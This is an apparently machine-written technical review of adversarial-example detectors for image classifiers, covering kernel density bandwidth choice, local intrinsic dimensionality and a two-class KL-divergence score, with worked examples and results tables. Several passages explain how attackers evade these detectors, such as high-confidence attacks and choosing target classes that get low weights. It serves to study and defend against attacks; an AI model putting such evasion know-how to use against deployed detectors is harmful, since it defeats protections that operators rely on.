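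In the one-dimensional example, with σ = 0.5, the nearest of the three training examples contributes 98.5% of the density at 2.2, in the gap between the classes. At 3.2, among the data, the nearest example contributes 52%, rising to 99% with σ = 0.1. So even at a moderate bandwidth, the detector behaves like a nearest-neighbour test for isolated inputs, which it is meant to flag.

It is less clear how well the description fits the detector that Carlini and Wagner tested, because they report no value for σ. The attacker with a separate 5% of the data still succeeded without any of the defender's stored examples. This suggests that either many examples contributed to each density or one nearest neighbour was about as good as another.

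The detector also differs from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the closest class. The detector compares the input only with the predicted class, so it can accept an input that is even closer to another class. For small σ, choosing the class with the highest density would be nearest-neighbour classification.

### Why digits and photographs might differ

Carlini and Wagner supported their diagnosis by citing earlier work in which a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel resisted attacks on MNIST. This kind of classifier sums the same kernel values as the detector, with positive weights for training examples of one class and negative weights for the other. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports such a result for an easy two-class digit task. Reducing σ² from 1 to 0.1 lowered the test error from 1.1% to 0.5% and doubled the measured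 robustness from 0.16 to 0.32.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference between datasets in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, which compared several kernel-based classifiers with conventionally trained neural networks. The kernel classifiers were more robust on three MNIST-like datasets of small greyscale images, and narrower kernels made them more robust. In a smaller set of tests on CIFAR-10, a LeNet did about as well as the kernel classifiers when the attack limited the Euclidean size of the change, and better when it limited the change to each pixel.

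*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a reason why distances could help with digits. Some pixels are dark in nearly all images of both a 1 and a 7. Brightening one of them in a test image moves that image away from the training examples of both digits by about the same amount, so its nearest neighbour may well stay the same, though a neural network can respond strongly to that pixel. To change a 1's nearest neighbour to a 7, an attacker has to add something that looks like part of a 7.

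*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that attacks designed for a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST produced digits that began to look like the target class. Attacks that reduced a hardened network to 0% accuracy left the nearest-neighbour classifier at 78%. These results are consistent with the visible changes that Carlini and Wagner needed on MNIST.

However, these results are for distances between pixels, while the detector uses distances between feature vectors, which come from the same network that the attacker is trying to fool. If brightening a dark pixel makes the network respond as it would to a 7, the feature vector moves towards the 7s and the nearest-neighbour test becomes easier to pass. The argument from pixels applies to the detector only if the network's features for digits are hard to move in this way.

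An attacker can move a photograph's features a long way with very small changes to the image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered photographs so that their features matched those of an unrelated "guide" image, while changing no colour value by more than 10 out of 255. In the last hidden layer of one large network, the altered photograph shared all three nearest neighbours with the guide in 71% of cases, and at least two in 95%. A nearest-neighbour test on those features would be unlikely to distinguish the altered photograph from a real member of the guide's class.

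The method often failed on handwritten digits. Sabour and colleagues succeeded with some MNIST images, but others required changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible. This supports the diagnosis for MNIST, but they had the same difficulty with some CIFAR-10 images. Their results therefore show a clearer difference between small and large images than between digits and photographs.

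Sabour and colleagues also found that attacks aimed only at changing the label did not leave the features close to their nearest neighbour. Feinman and colleagues had assumed this about adversarial examples. It makes the 80% on CIFAR-10 harder to explain, because that attacker was not aiming at the features either. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports contrary evidence from large photographs, where most altered images had features far from those of real images of the original class and close to those of the target class.

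Clean photographs are probably more spread out within their class than digits are, so a threshold that accepts them leaves more room for attacks, which may explain part of the difference. Carlini and Wagner also found that changing a label took about a tenth as much distortion on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. They did not test their nearest-neighbour explanation and described the contrast between the two datasets as an interesting question for future work.

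### Advice on evaluation

After testing ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner recommended, among other things, that researchers start with a strong attack and not rely on the fast gradient sign method or the saliency map attack alone. One of the other detectors, a second network attached to the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of inputs from those two attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%. On MNIST, dropout uncertainty detected 96% of inputs from the weak attacks and 75% of those from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

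A detector that passes this test still needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. On MNIST, the density detector caught the strong attack until the attacker took the density into account.

They also advised against testing only on MNIST. Another of the ten detectors broke images down into principal components, patterns ordered by how much of the variation between images they explain. On MNIST, the last components contributed much more to adversarial digits than to real ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, where real digits are almost always completely black but attacks leave faint marks. The difference came from a quirk of the dataset and disappeared on CIFAR-10. In their talk on the paper, they advised separating the artefacts of one attack from the intrinsic properties of adversarial examples.

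Finally, they asked researchers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Not all later studies have done so. *PASA* (2024) sets thresholds for false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, then measures the actual rates on new images, since a threshold rarely gives exactly the same rate on a different set of images. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) allows a false positive rate of 10%, though it recommends a stricter standard for future work.

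*MEAD* (2022) makes the test harder in a different way, by running many attacks on each image and counting the image as detected only if the detector catches every attack that changed the label. If five attacks succeed on an image and the detector has an independent 90% chance of catching each, it catches all five only 59% of the time. Averaging over the five attacks would give a detection rate of 90%, even though an attacker who can try all of them needs only one to get through.

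## Choosing the bandwidth: the 2018 comparison with local intrinsic dimensionality

Changing the bandwidth σ can change which inputs the density detector flags, even on the same network. Ma and colleagues tuned σ separately for each dataset when they compared the density detector with their own, which uses local intrinsic dimensionality and has no bandwidth.

### What the bandwidth changes

The one-dimensional example used σ = 0.5, with the predicted class's training features at 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. The table shows the class densities recalculated with a narrower and a wider kernel, and adds a second clean input at 3.25.

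| Input | Feature | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean input | 3.4 | 0.123 | 0.575 | 0.957 |
| Typical clean input | 3.25 | 0.0013 | 0.554 | 0.946 |
| Unusual clean input | 4.6 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.082 | 0.727 |
| Attacked input, just past the boundary | 2.2 | 5 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.026 | 0.651 |
| Attacked input, pushed further | 3.2 | 0.0061 | 0.542 | 0.940 |
| AUC | | 67% | 83% | 83% |

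At σ = 0.1, the clean input at 3.4 scores about 95 times as high as the clean input at 3.25. This difference is meaningless, because both are ordinary members of the class and one just happens to lie closer to a training example. But it makes detection worse, because the attacked input at 3.2 now scores higher than the clean one at 3.25. Feinman and colleagues call such an estimate "spiky" and point out that a larger training set fills the gaps between examples, which allows a narrower bandwidth.

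At σ = 2, the scores are much closer together. The clean input at 3.4 has only 1.5 times the density of the attacked input at 2.2, down from 22 times at σ = 0.5. But the order of the five inputs hasn't changed, so the AUC is still 83% and a carefully placed threshold would work as well as before.

A wide kernel does real damage when a class has a more complicated shape. For large σ, the kernel is close to 1 − d²/σ², and averaging over the class gives

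class density ≈ 1 − ( ‖f(x) − m‖² + v ) / σ²,

where m is the mean of the class's feature vectors and v is their average squared distance from it. Since v is the same for every input, the detector ends up ranking inputs by their distance from the centre of the class. Suppose a class has training features at 3 and 5 and nothing in between. At σ = 2, an input at 4, in the empty middle, has a density of 0.78, while an input at 3, exactly on a training example, has only 0.68. At σ = 0.5 the densities are 0.02 and 0.50, which is the right way round.

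The detector therefore approximates a test of distance to the nearest training example when σ is small, as the bounds in the previous section showed, and a test of distance to the class mean when σ is large.

Very narrow kernels also cause a numerical problem. In single-precision arithmetic, a kernel value becomes exactly zero at distances beyond about 10σ. If that happens for every training example, the density is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the detector cannot rank the isolated inputs it is meant to find. Working with logarithms throughout avoids this.

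No single bandwidth is right for all networks. If a network's activations were all ten times larger, σ would have to be ten times larger to give the same scores. Distances also tend to grow with the number of units in the layer. The code for Ma and colleagues' experiments, *lid adversarial subspace detection* (Ma, 2018), prints a warning that the bandwidth needs to be tuned again if the model is changed.

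### Tuning on clean data

Feinman and colleagues mention a standard rule of choosing the bandwidth that maximises the log-likelihood of the training data. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the density at each data point, so it is higher when the bandwidth gives high density to the places where data occur.

The rule fails with the detector's formula as it stands, because that formula leaves out the normalising constant. Widening the kernel raises every kernel value towards 1, so the rule would always choose the widest kernel on offer. In D dimensions the properly normalised density is

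(1/n) · (πσ²)^(−D/2) · Σ exp( −‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

The constant makes a wide kernel lower as well as broader, so that widening it has a cost.

The rule also fails if each training example counts towards its own density. An example is at distance zero from itself, so it contributes (1/n) · (πσ²)^(−D/2), which grows without limit as σ shrinks, and the rule would choose a bandwidth of zero. The usual remedy is to score each example using only the others, or to score a separate set of held-out examples. For the three training features at 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, scoring each from the other two gives a best σ of about 0.88.

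Choosing the bandwidth by likelihood requires no adversarial examples, so a defender can do it without guessing which attacks will come. But likelihood measures how well the density estimate fits clean data, not how well it separates clean inputs from attacked ones. A bandwidth can fit most of a class well and still rank inputs badly at the edges, where the detector has to make its decisions.

### Tuning on attacks

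For each dataset, Ma and colleagues instead chose the bandwidth with the highest detection AUC, averaged over five attacks. They tried values up to 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and compared them using cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data for testing. The chosen bandwidths were 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN.

This rule doesn't need the normalising constant, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. However, it requires examples of attacks, and Ma and colleagues tuned the bandwidth on the same five kinds that they used in the test. Their density results therefore apply to a defender who knows the kinds of attack in advance. The same bandwidth might not suit a new attack, and the average over five attacks may already hide differences between them.

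The AUC of kernel density varied more with the bandwidth than the AUC of local intrinsic dimensionality did with the number of neighbours. The best bandwidth for MNIST was almost 15 times the best one for CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues remarked that simpler datasets such as MNIST and SVHN need quite high bandwidths. The networks could equally be the cause, since each dataset had a different network design and the scale of the activations may also have differed.

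The code gives some reason to doubt that simple images need wide kernels. A comment lists bandwidths tuned separately for each class, though the program uses a single bandwidth for each dataset. The per-class bandwidths for MNIST range from 0.13 to 0.34, less than a tenth of the single value of 3.79. For CIFAR-10 all ten are 0.1, and for SVHN nine are 0.1 and one is 0.13. These per-class values and the 3.79 all fall on a grid of twenty values between 0.1 and 10. So 0.1 was probably the smallest value in the search, and the best bandwidths for CIFAR-10 and SVHN may be smaller.

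The comment does not state what the per-class search maximised. Some months after the paper appeared, Ma also added batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, so the two sets of values may belong to different networks. The tenfold difference on MNIST could come from the tuning rule, the network or both.

If each class has its own bandwidth, the normalising constant also shifts each class's scores by a different amount, so the detector can no longer leave it out. In 128 dimensions, going from σ = 0.13 to σ = 0.34 changes the logarithm of the constant by more than 120, which could easily exceed the differences between inputs. Each class would then need its own threshold.

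### The same number in different formulas

The meaning of a bandwidth also depends on the kernel formula. Feinman and colleagues print the kernel as exp(−d²/σ²), while Ma and colleagues' code passes its bandwidths to scikit-learn, a Python library whose Gaussian kernel is exp(−d²/2h²). The two agree when σ is √2 times h, so Ma and colleagues' bandwidths correspond to σ = 5.36 for MNIST, 0.37 for CIFAR-10 and 1.41 for SVHN. Using their CIFAR-10 bandwidth of 0.26 directly as σ would square every kernel value.

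*Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* uses the printed formula but sets σ² = 1/0.26 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, so 0.26 multiplies the squared distance instead of being the width. The table shows how much the resulting kernels differ.

| Use of 0.26 | Kernel | Equivalent σ | Kernel value at d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ in the printed formula | exp(−14.8 d²) | 0.26 | 0.025 |
| h in scikit-learn | exp(−7.4 d²) | 0.37 | 0.157 |
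| 1/σ² | exp(−0.26 d²) | 1.96 | 0.937 |

There is little evidence that somebody misread the number. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* reports results for a 32-layer residual network, which could well need a σ near 2, and it uses a second setting, σ² = 0.1/0.26, for a network trained by another method. Still, two studies may report different bandwidths because of the formula, the scale of the features or a real difference in the data, and the reported values alone aren't enough to tell which.

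### A case that density cannot distinguish

Ma and colleagues' main objection to density would remain even with a perfectly tuned bandwidth. They constructed a set of points in which an adversarial example and a normal one have the same kernel density (0.92), the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance (50) and the same mean distance to their nearest neighbours (0.19), so no threshold on any of these measures can separate them.

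The two points differ in how their neighbours are arranged. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures this by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so a point on an evenly covered sheet gains four times as many neighbours. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times the volume. In m dimensions, volume grows as r to the power m, so the growth between two radii reveals the dimension:

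m = log(V₂/V₁) / log(r₂/r₁).

For data, the volume gives way to F(r), the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the input. The definition is then

LID(r) = r · F′(r) / F(r),

where F′ is the rate at which F increases with r. The LID of the input is the limit of this as r goes to zero. If F(r) is proportional to r to the power m, the formula gives exactly m.

Nobody knows F for real images, so Ma and colleagues estimated LID from the distances r₁ to r_k between the input and its k nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

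estimated LID = − [ (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / r_k ) ]⁻¹.

The LID estimate is high when the neighbours are all at about the same distance, and low when some are much closer than others. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. Four neighbours at 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 2.8 have the same mean distance, 2.5, but give an estimate of 8.5. In the constructed case, the adversarial point had an estimated LID of 4.36 and the normal point had 1.53.

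The formula for local intrinsic dimensionality uses only ratios of distances, so rescaling all the features by the same factor has no effect. This removes one of the main difficulties with the bandwidth, although the user still has to choose k.

### Why attacked inputs might have a higher dimension

Ma and colleagues, like Feinman and colleagues, started from the idea that clean images lie on a thin surface. An attack can alter every pixel, so it can push an image off the surface in any of a very large number of directions. They expected the neighbours of an altered image to come from the surfaces of more than one class, and so together to span more dimensions than any one of those surfaces does.

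The one-dimensional example shows a simple version of this. Unlike the density detector, LID takes neighbours from all classes. For the attacked input at 2.2, the nearest three training features are at distances 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3, and one of them belongs to the source class. The estimated LID is 5.3, compared with 1.4 for the clean input at 3.4 and 2.2 for the unusual one at 4.6. The attacked input at 3.2 is surrounded by the wrong class and has an estimated LID of only 1.3, the lowest of the four, so LID misses it as well.

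Every point here is on a line, so the true dimension is 1 and the estimate of 5.3 is far too high. Three neighbours are too few for a good estimate, but the example also shows that an input can get a high score just by being far from its neighbours, because they then all lie at similar distances from it.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the neighbours came from random batches of 100 clean images, with k = 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and k = 30 for SVHN. Such a batch holds about ten images of each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of even a typical clean image must include about ten from other classes. If the neighbours from its own class are at distance 1 and the others at distance 5, the LID estimate is 1.2, compared with 9.0 for an altered image with ten neighbours at distance 4 and ten at distance 5. Some of LID's success may therefore come from comparing distances to different classes,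 and have little to do with dimension.

Ma and colleagues estimated local intrinsic dimensionality at each layer of the network, 26 for CIFAR-10, and combined the estimates with logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, the estimates distinguished attacked images only in the fully connected layers near the output, and did so best at the final softmax layer. This fits earlier findings, summarised in *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Shouraki, 2025), that the intrinsic dimension of clean images peaks in the middle of a network and falls towards the output. An unusually high value should therefore stand out more in the last layers.

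### How the two measures compared

Ma and colleagues followed the set-up of Feinman and colleagues, using similar networks and counting noisy images as negatives. They trained each detector on 80% of the test images that the network labelled correctly and tested it on the other 20%, using equal numbers of clean, noisy and altered images. The table gives the AUC of class density alone and of LID.

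| Attack | MNIST, density | MNIST, LID | CIFAR-10, density | CIFAR-10, LID | SVHN, density | SVHN, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 78.12% | 96.89% | 64.92% | 82.38% | 70.39% | 97.61% |
| Iterative, early-stopping | 98.14% | 99.60% | 68.38% | 82.51% | 77.18% | 87.55% |
| Iterative, long-running | 98.61% | 99.83% | 98.70% | 99.78% | 99.57% | 99.72% |
| Saliency map | 68.77% | 92.24% | 85.77% | 95.87% | 86.46% | 95.07% |
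| Carlini-Wagner | 95.15% | 99.24% | 91.35% | 98.94% | 87.41% | 97.60% |

LID did better in all fifteen comparisons, often by a large margin. But the comparison was uneven because the density detector used one number from one layer, while the LID detector used a number from every layer and learned how to weight them from examples of the attack being tested. Ma and colleagues did not test a detector that combined densities from all layers in the same way, so some of LID's advantage may come from the additional layers.

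Density's contribution to the detector that combines it with dropout uncertainty depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, density alone was weak against the early-stopping attack, with an AUC of 68.38%. Adding dropout uncertainty raised the AUC to 81.33%, so most of the combined detector's success there came from uncertainty. Against the long-running attack, most of the success came from density, which reached 98.70% alone and 98.90% with uncertainty added.

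This pattern contradicts the simplest version of the one-dimensional example, in which density is lowest just past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, images that had just crossed the boundary were hard to tell from clean ones, while images pushed far beyond it were easy to spot. The boundary seems to run through regions about as dense as those where many clean images lie, and the long-running attack seems to push images past the wrong class's data, like the input at 5.0 in the example.

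The Carlini-Wagner result is the most surprising. Ma and colleagues used the Euclidean version of the attack, which changed CIFAR-10 images by an average of only 0.37, compared with 2.70 for the version Feinman and colleagues used. Density alone still reached 91.35%, so large changes to the image cannot be the main reason the original detector did well.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the attack raised the density of 80% of CIFAR-10 images, which limits the AUC to at most 68%. Half of the negatives in Ma and colleagues' test were noisy images, but this cannot explain the difference, because even if the detector had ranked all of them correctly, its AUC on clean images alone would have to be at least 82.7%. The two studies used different networks, and the densities must have behaved differently in each.

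Ma and colleagues also trained each detector on the fast gradient method and tested it on the other attacks on CIFAR-10. This should not change the AUCs for density, because logistic regression on a single measurement can only preserve or reverse the order of the scores. Three of the four stayed within a percentage point, but the AUC for the long-running attack fell from 98.70% to 89.71%, which Ma and colleagues don't explain. LID fell from 99.78% to 91.61% on the same attack, from 98.94% to 93.32% on the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 95.87% to 89.93% on the saliency map attack, so some of its advantage depended on training on the attack used in the test.

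### Where local intrinsic dimensionality fails

Ma and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack only with κ = 0, which produces images just past the decision boundary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested higher-confidence versions on the networks that Ma and colleagues had released. For every setting, Lu and colleagues trained a new LID detector on examples from the same attack at the same confidence, which favours the defender.

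| Confidence κ | CIFAR-10, AUC | CIFAR-10, attacks detected | MNIST, AUC | MNIST, attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05% | 89.17% | 89.19% | 58.56% |
| 10 | 93.87% | 65.35% | 85.99% | 53.83% |
| 20 | 83.24% | 43.18% | 78.61% | 36.79% |
| 30 | 82.87% | 43.31% | 77.75% | 31.45% |
| 40 | 82.87% | 40.38% | 81.94% | 48.89% |

The CIFAR-10 result at κ = 0 is close to Ma and colleagues', but on MNIST LID reached only 89.19%, about ten points less than they had reported. On both datasets the detector became much weaker as confidence rose. The one-dimensional example suggests that this happens because an input deep inside the wrong class has most of its neighbours in that class, so its neighbours no longer lie at similar distances and the LID estimate falls.

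At κ = 20, the detector missed more than half of the attacks on CIFAR-10, despite an AUC above 80%. Low-confidence attacks could also evade it. With κ = 0 on CIFAR-10, it caught only 43% of the images from one version of the elastic-net attack, which resembles the Carlini-Wagner attack but also penalises the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels.

In practice, a defender would not know the attacker's confidence level. Lu and colleagues therefore trained detectors on a mixture of all five levels, using five times as many adversarial examples. The detectors got worse, and on CIFAR-10 detection of the κ = 0 Carlini-Wagner attack fell from 89% to 45%. If low-confidence attacks raise the LID of some layers and high-confidence attacks do not, it would be hard to fit both with a single set of weights, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

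They also tried transferred examples, which an attacker makes using one network and then sends to another. On MNIST, the strongest elastic-net examples fooled the second network about 98% of the time and the detector caught 31%, so roughly two thirds got through with a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged only 1% of the transferred Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0, but most of the attacks it missed were harmless because the second network labelled 96% of the images correctly. Of the strongest elastic-net examples on CIFAR-10, 31% fooled the second network, and the detector caught a little over a third of those.

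Mao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Characterize Adversarial Subspaces*, tested LID on newer networks and larger datasets. It still did well against the fast gradient method, with AUCs between 92% and 100%. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, its AUC was between 73% and 89% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and between 62% and 76% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, which contains large photographs, it was 72% with one network and 64% with another. When they trained the detector on the iterative attack against one network and tested it on two other attacks against a different network, its AUC was about 50%, no better than guessing. With the two networks exchanged, the AUCs were 58% and 53%.

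None of these attackers tried to lower the LID of their images. Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector, by adding the LID near the output to the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises. The attack failed on every image when the detector used all layers, and on at least 95.7% of images when it used only one layer. They concluded that including LID in the attack did not make detection harder, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found that including density did.

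New attacks overturned that conclusion within months. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this defence to 5% without changing any pixel value by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mao and colleagues reported that 72% of their informed attacks fooled the LID detector.

Researchers still use intrinsic dimension for detection. Razmjoo and colleagues measure the dimension of gradients, the changes that each input would cause to the network's weights during training. They expect attacked inputs to have a lower dimension than clean ones, whereas Ma and colleagues expected a higher dimension in the activations. Razmjoo and colleagues report detection rates above 92% on CIFAR-10 for a range of attacks. However, they define the gradient using an input's true label. An operator would have to use the predicted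 label instead, which is wrong for an attacked input.

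## Comparing the predicted class with a second class: Miller, Wang and Kesidis

The density detector measures how well an input fits its predicted class and ignores the other classes. But an attacker starts from an image of one of those other classes, and the altered image's features may still resemble that class. In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) built a detector that uses this resemblance.

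Miller, Wang and Kesidis reasoned that an attacker wants the change to go unnoticed, so the altered image must still look like its source class to a person. If its features keep some of that likeness, the image should be too unusual for its predicted class and too typical of its source class. They called this comparison between classes ADA (anomaly detection of attacks).

### Turning two densities into one score

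The method has to guess the source class. The basic version works as follows.

1. Compute the input's feature vector, its predicted class and its density under every class.
2. Take the class with the highest density, leaving out the predicted class, as the presumed source class.
3. Divide the densities under the predicted class and the presumed source class by their sum. This gives two probabilities, P = (P₁, P₂), with the predicted class first.
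4. Take the network's own probabilities for the same two classes and divide them by their sum, which gives Q = (Q₁, Q₂).
5. Raise an alarm if the Kullback-Leibler divergence of P from Q exceeds a threshold.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities disagree. For two classes it is

D = P₁ · log(P₁/Q₁) + P₂ · log(P₂/Q₂),

which is zero when P and Q are equal. P depends on where the training examples lie, while Q depends on where the network has drawn its boundary. D is therefore large when the training examples favour one class and the network confidently picks the other. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and Miller and colleagues found that this order detected attacks better than the reverse.

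No step requires examples of attacks. For the kernel version, Miller and colleagues chose the bandwidth that maximised the likelihood of the training images, whereas Ma and colleagues had tuned it on the attacks themselves.

### When the score stays low

Some weaknesses follow from the formula alone, without any experiment. Suppose the density under the predicted class is far higher than the density under any other class. P then tends to (1, 0), the second term of D vanishes, and the score becomes

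D ≈ −log Q₁.

This score depends only on the network's confidence. It is 0.05 when Q₁ is 0.95 and 0.0001 when Q₁ is 0.9999, so an attack that the network classifies with high confidence gets a lower score than a clean input that it classifies with less confidence.

If the presumed source class has a much higher density, P tends to (0, 1) and D ≈ −log Q₂. Greater confidence in the wrong class now makes an attack easier to detect, because the score rises from 2.3 to 4.6 as Q₂ falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The method should therefore work best on inputs that the network confidently mislabels but whose features still lie among the source class's data.

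That combination is hard to achieve in the last hidden layer, because a confident wrong label requires moving the feature vector well past the boundary, which usually takes it away from the source class. The density curves that Feinman and colleagues plotted for MNIST also usually crossed near the step where the label changed, so there were usually few steps at which the densities and the network could disagree.

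The one-dimensional example with σ = 0.5 shows both cases. The source class has training features at 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and the predicted class at 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. Suppose the network's boundary is at 1.8 rather than at the midpoint between the classes, 2.0, so the network mislabels an attacked input at 1.9 even though the source class's examples are closer. The network's probabilities in the table are invented.

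| Input | Feature | Density under predicted class | P | Q | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked input, just past the boundary | 1.9 | 0.003 | (0.17, 0.83) | (0.90, 0.10) | 1.48 |
| Attacked input, slightly further | 2.2 | 0.026 | (0.96, 0.04) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.024 |
| Typical clean input | 3.4 | 0.575 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.051 |
| Unusual clean input | 4.6 | 0.082 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.010 |

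The attack at 1.9 stands out clearly, but the one at 2.2 gets a lower score than the typical clean input. A threshold of 0.1 on the single density would catch both attacks, at the cost of a false alarm at 4.6. The two-class score avoids that false alarm but misses the second attack. (A network with only one feature could not produce all these probabilities, since its confidence would rise steadily with the feature, but a network with hundreds of features could.)

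The score also doesn't depend on how low the densities are overall. Multiplying both by the same factor leaves P unchanged, so densities of 0.5 and 0.05 give the same P as densities of 0.000005 and 0.0000005. An input can be extremely unusual for its predicted class and still get a low score, as long as it is even more unusual for every other class.

An attacked input at 5.0, on the far side of the predicted class, is such a case. Its density is only 0.006, low enough for the original detector to flag, but P is almost (1, 0), so the score is close to zero if the network is confident. This could matter for the long-running iterative attack, which density alone detected well on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues did not test that attack.

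### Classes that differ in size or spread, and classes that overlap

The following examples are also calculations rather than measurements.

When classes differ in size, the detector's score depends on whether it averages the kernel values or sums them. Suppose the predicted class in the example had ten times as many training examples, spread in the same way. The attacked input at 1.9 would still score 1.48 with averages, but with sums P would become (0.67, 0.33) and the score would fall to 0.20. Summing therefore makes attacks that target a large class harder to detect.

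Using averages causes a different problem, because a network trained on unbalanced data learns to favour the larger class. For a clean input with equal average densities under both classes, P is (0.5, 0.5), but a network that has learnt the class sizes would give Q = (0.91, 0.09). The score would then be 0.55 even without an attack. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have classes of similar or equal size, so experiments on them would not reveal either problem.

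Differences in spread matter even when the classes are the same size. Suppose the clean members of one class are often 1.5 away from their nearest training example, while those of a more compact class are rarely more than 0.3 away. A clean input of the first class might then be 1.5 from its own class's nearest example and 1.0 from the compact class's. It would be ordinary in its own class and very unusual in the other. But if the nearest example dominates each density, P is (0.007, 0.993), and with Q = (0.95, 0.05) the score is 2.94, about twice that of the attack at 1.9.

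The same bias hides attacks in the other direction. If an attacker moves an image of the widely spread class to within 1.0 of the compact class, its P is (0.993, 0.007), so its score is low even though it is very different from a normal member of its predicted class.

Where two classes overlap, a clean input can have equal densities under both. If the network still outputs class probabilities Q = (0.99, 0.01), the score is 1.61. This confidence may be justified, because the network was trained to separate the classes and the density estimate was not. Cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 are obvious candidates for this kind of false alarm.

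The method can also guess the wrong source class. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a truck so that the network classifies it as a cat. The altered image has a density of 0.010 under cat, 0.012 under dog and 0.011 under truck, and the network gives these classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The method compares cat with dog and gets a score of 0.66. Comparing cat with truck, the true source class, would have given 1.68, because the network gives truck a much lower probability than dog.

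### Refinements

Miller and colleagues added several refinements that address some of these problems.

Miller, Wang and Kesidis average the score over every possible source class rather than guessing one, and weight each class by its share of the density. In the truck example this gives 1.15. They then divide each class's term by the rate at which the network normally mistakes that class for the predicted one. If the network labels 10% of dogs and 1% of trucks as cats, the dog term is multiplied by 10 and the truck term by 100, so the truck term dominates the result. An image that looks like both a cat and a truck is more suspicious than one that looks like both a cat and a dog, which may be an ordinary mistake.

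An attacker who can choose the target class can also exploit the weights. An attack that turns a dog into a cat gets a much smaller weight than one that turns a truck into a cat. Miller and colleagues picked each target class at random, so their average results include many unlikely pairs that a careful attacker would avoid.

Many networks replace negative activations with zero, but a Gaussian kernel centred on a small positive activation puts part of its weight below zero, where no data can occur. Miller and colleagues also refined the density estimate by taking the logarithm of the activations and then fitting a Gaussian mixture, which describes each class as a sum of a few bell-shaped clusters. Zero has no logarithm, so a small constant must first be added to the activations. A kernel density estimate is an extreme case of such a mixture, with one cluster per training example and all clusters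 the same size.

They also computed the score in several layers and used the highest value. An attack that looks normal in the last hidden layer may still look odd in an earlier one, where the features are less closely tied to the label.

The final version models pairs of features instead of the whole layer. It computes a score for each pair (79,800 of them in a layer with 400 features) and gives more weight to features with strong connections to the next layer. This is meant to catch attacks that disturb only a few features and so would hardly change the density of the whole layer.

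### Results on MNIST

The clearest test of whether a second class helps used fast gradient sign method attacks on MNIST. Both detectors applied Gaussian kernels to the last hidden layer, so they differed only in how they computed the score. The table gives their AUCs.

| Noise | One class | Two classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.46% | 97.03% |
| In the training and test images | 87.52% | 90.49% |
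| In the test images only | 78.25% | 92.01% |

The noise had the same mean and variance as the attack's changes. For the middle row, Miller and colleagues retrained the network on noisy images and made new attacks against it. For the last row, they kept the original network and tested the detectors on clean, noisy and attacked images together, so flagging a noisy image counted as a false alarm.

The second class made no useful difference without noise, but it raised the AUC by almost 14 points with noise that the network had not trained on. This is probably because unfamiliar noise moves an image away from the training data of every class. That lowers the single density and triggers false alarms, but P changes only if the density falls more under one class than under the other. It helps here that the score does not depend on the overall level of density, although this is a weakness against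 attacks that end up in empty space.

Replacing the kernels with a Gaussian mixture raised the two-class detector's AUC to 99.18% without noise but lowered it to 86.95% in the retrained, noisy case. Adding a second layer raised the AUC in that case to 95.69%.

The saliency map attack was harder for the versions that model a whole layer. The version with several layers and confusion weights reached an AUC of 93.97% on noise-free MNIST digits. Miller and colleagues reached 97% just by counting the separate white regions in the image, because a clean digit usually has one and the attack leaves isolated white dots. Modelling pairs of features raised the detector's AUC to 98.93%. We can't conclude much about attacks in general from the counting test, but it shows that a high AUC on MNIST does not require a sophisticated detector.

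### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues used a 16-layer network with 89.47% accuracy. These are the AUCs against the fast gradient sign method.

| Detector | AUC |
|---|---|
| One class, kernels, last hidden layer | 82.73% |
| Two classes, kernels, last hidden layer | 82.89% |
| Two classes, kernels, three layers | 85.67% |
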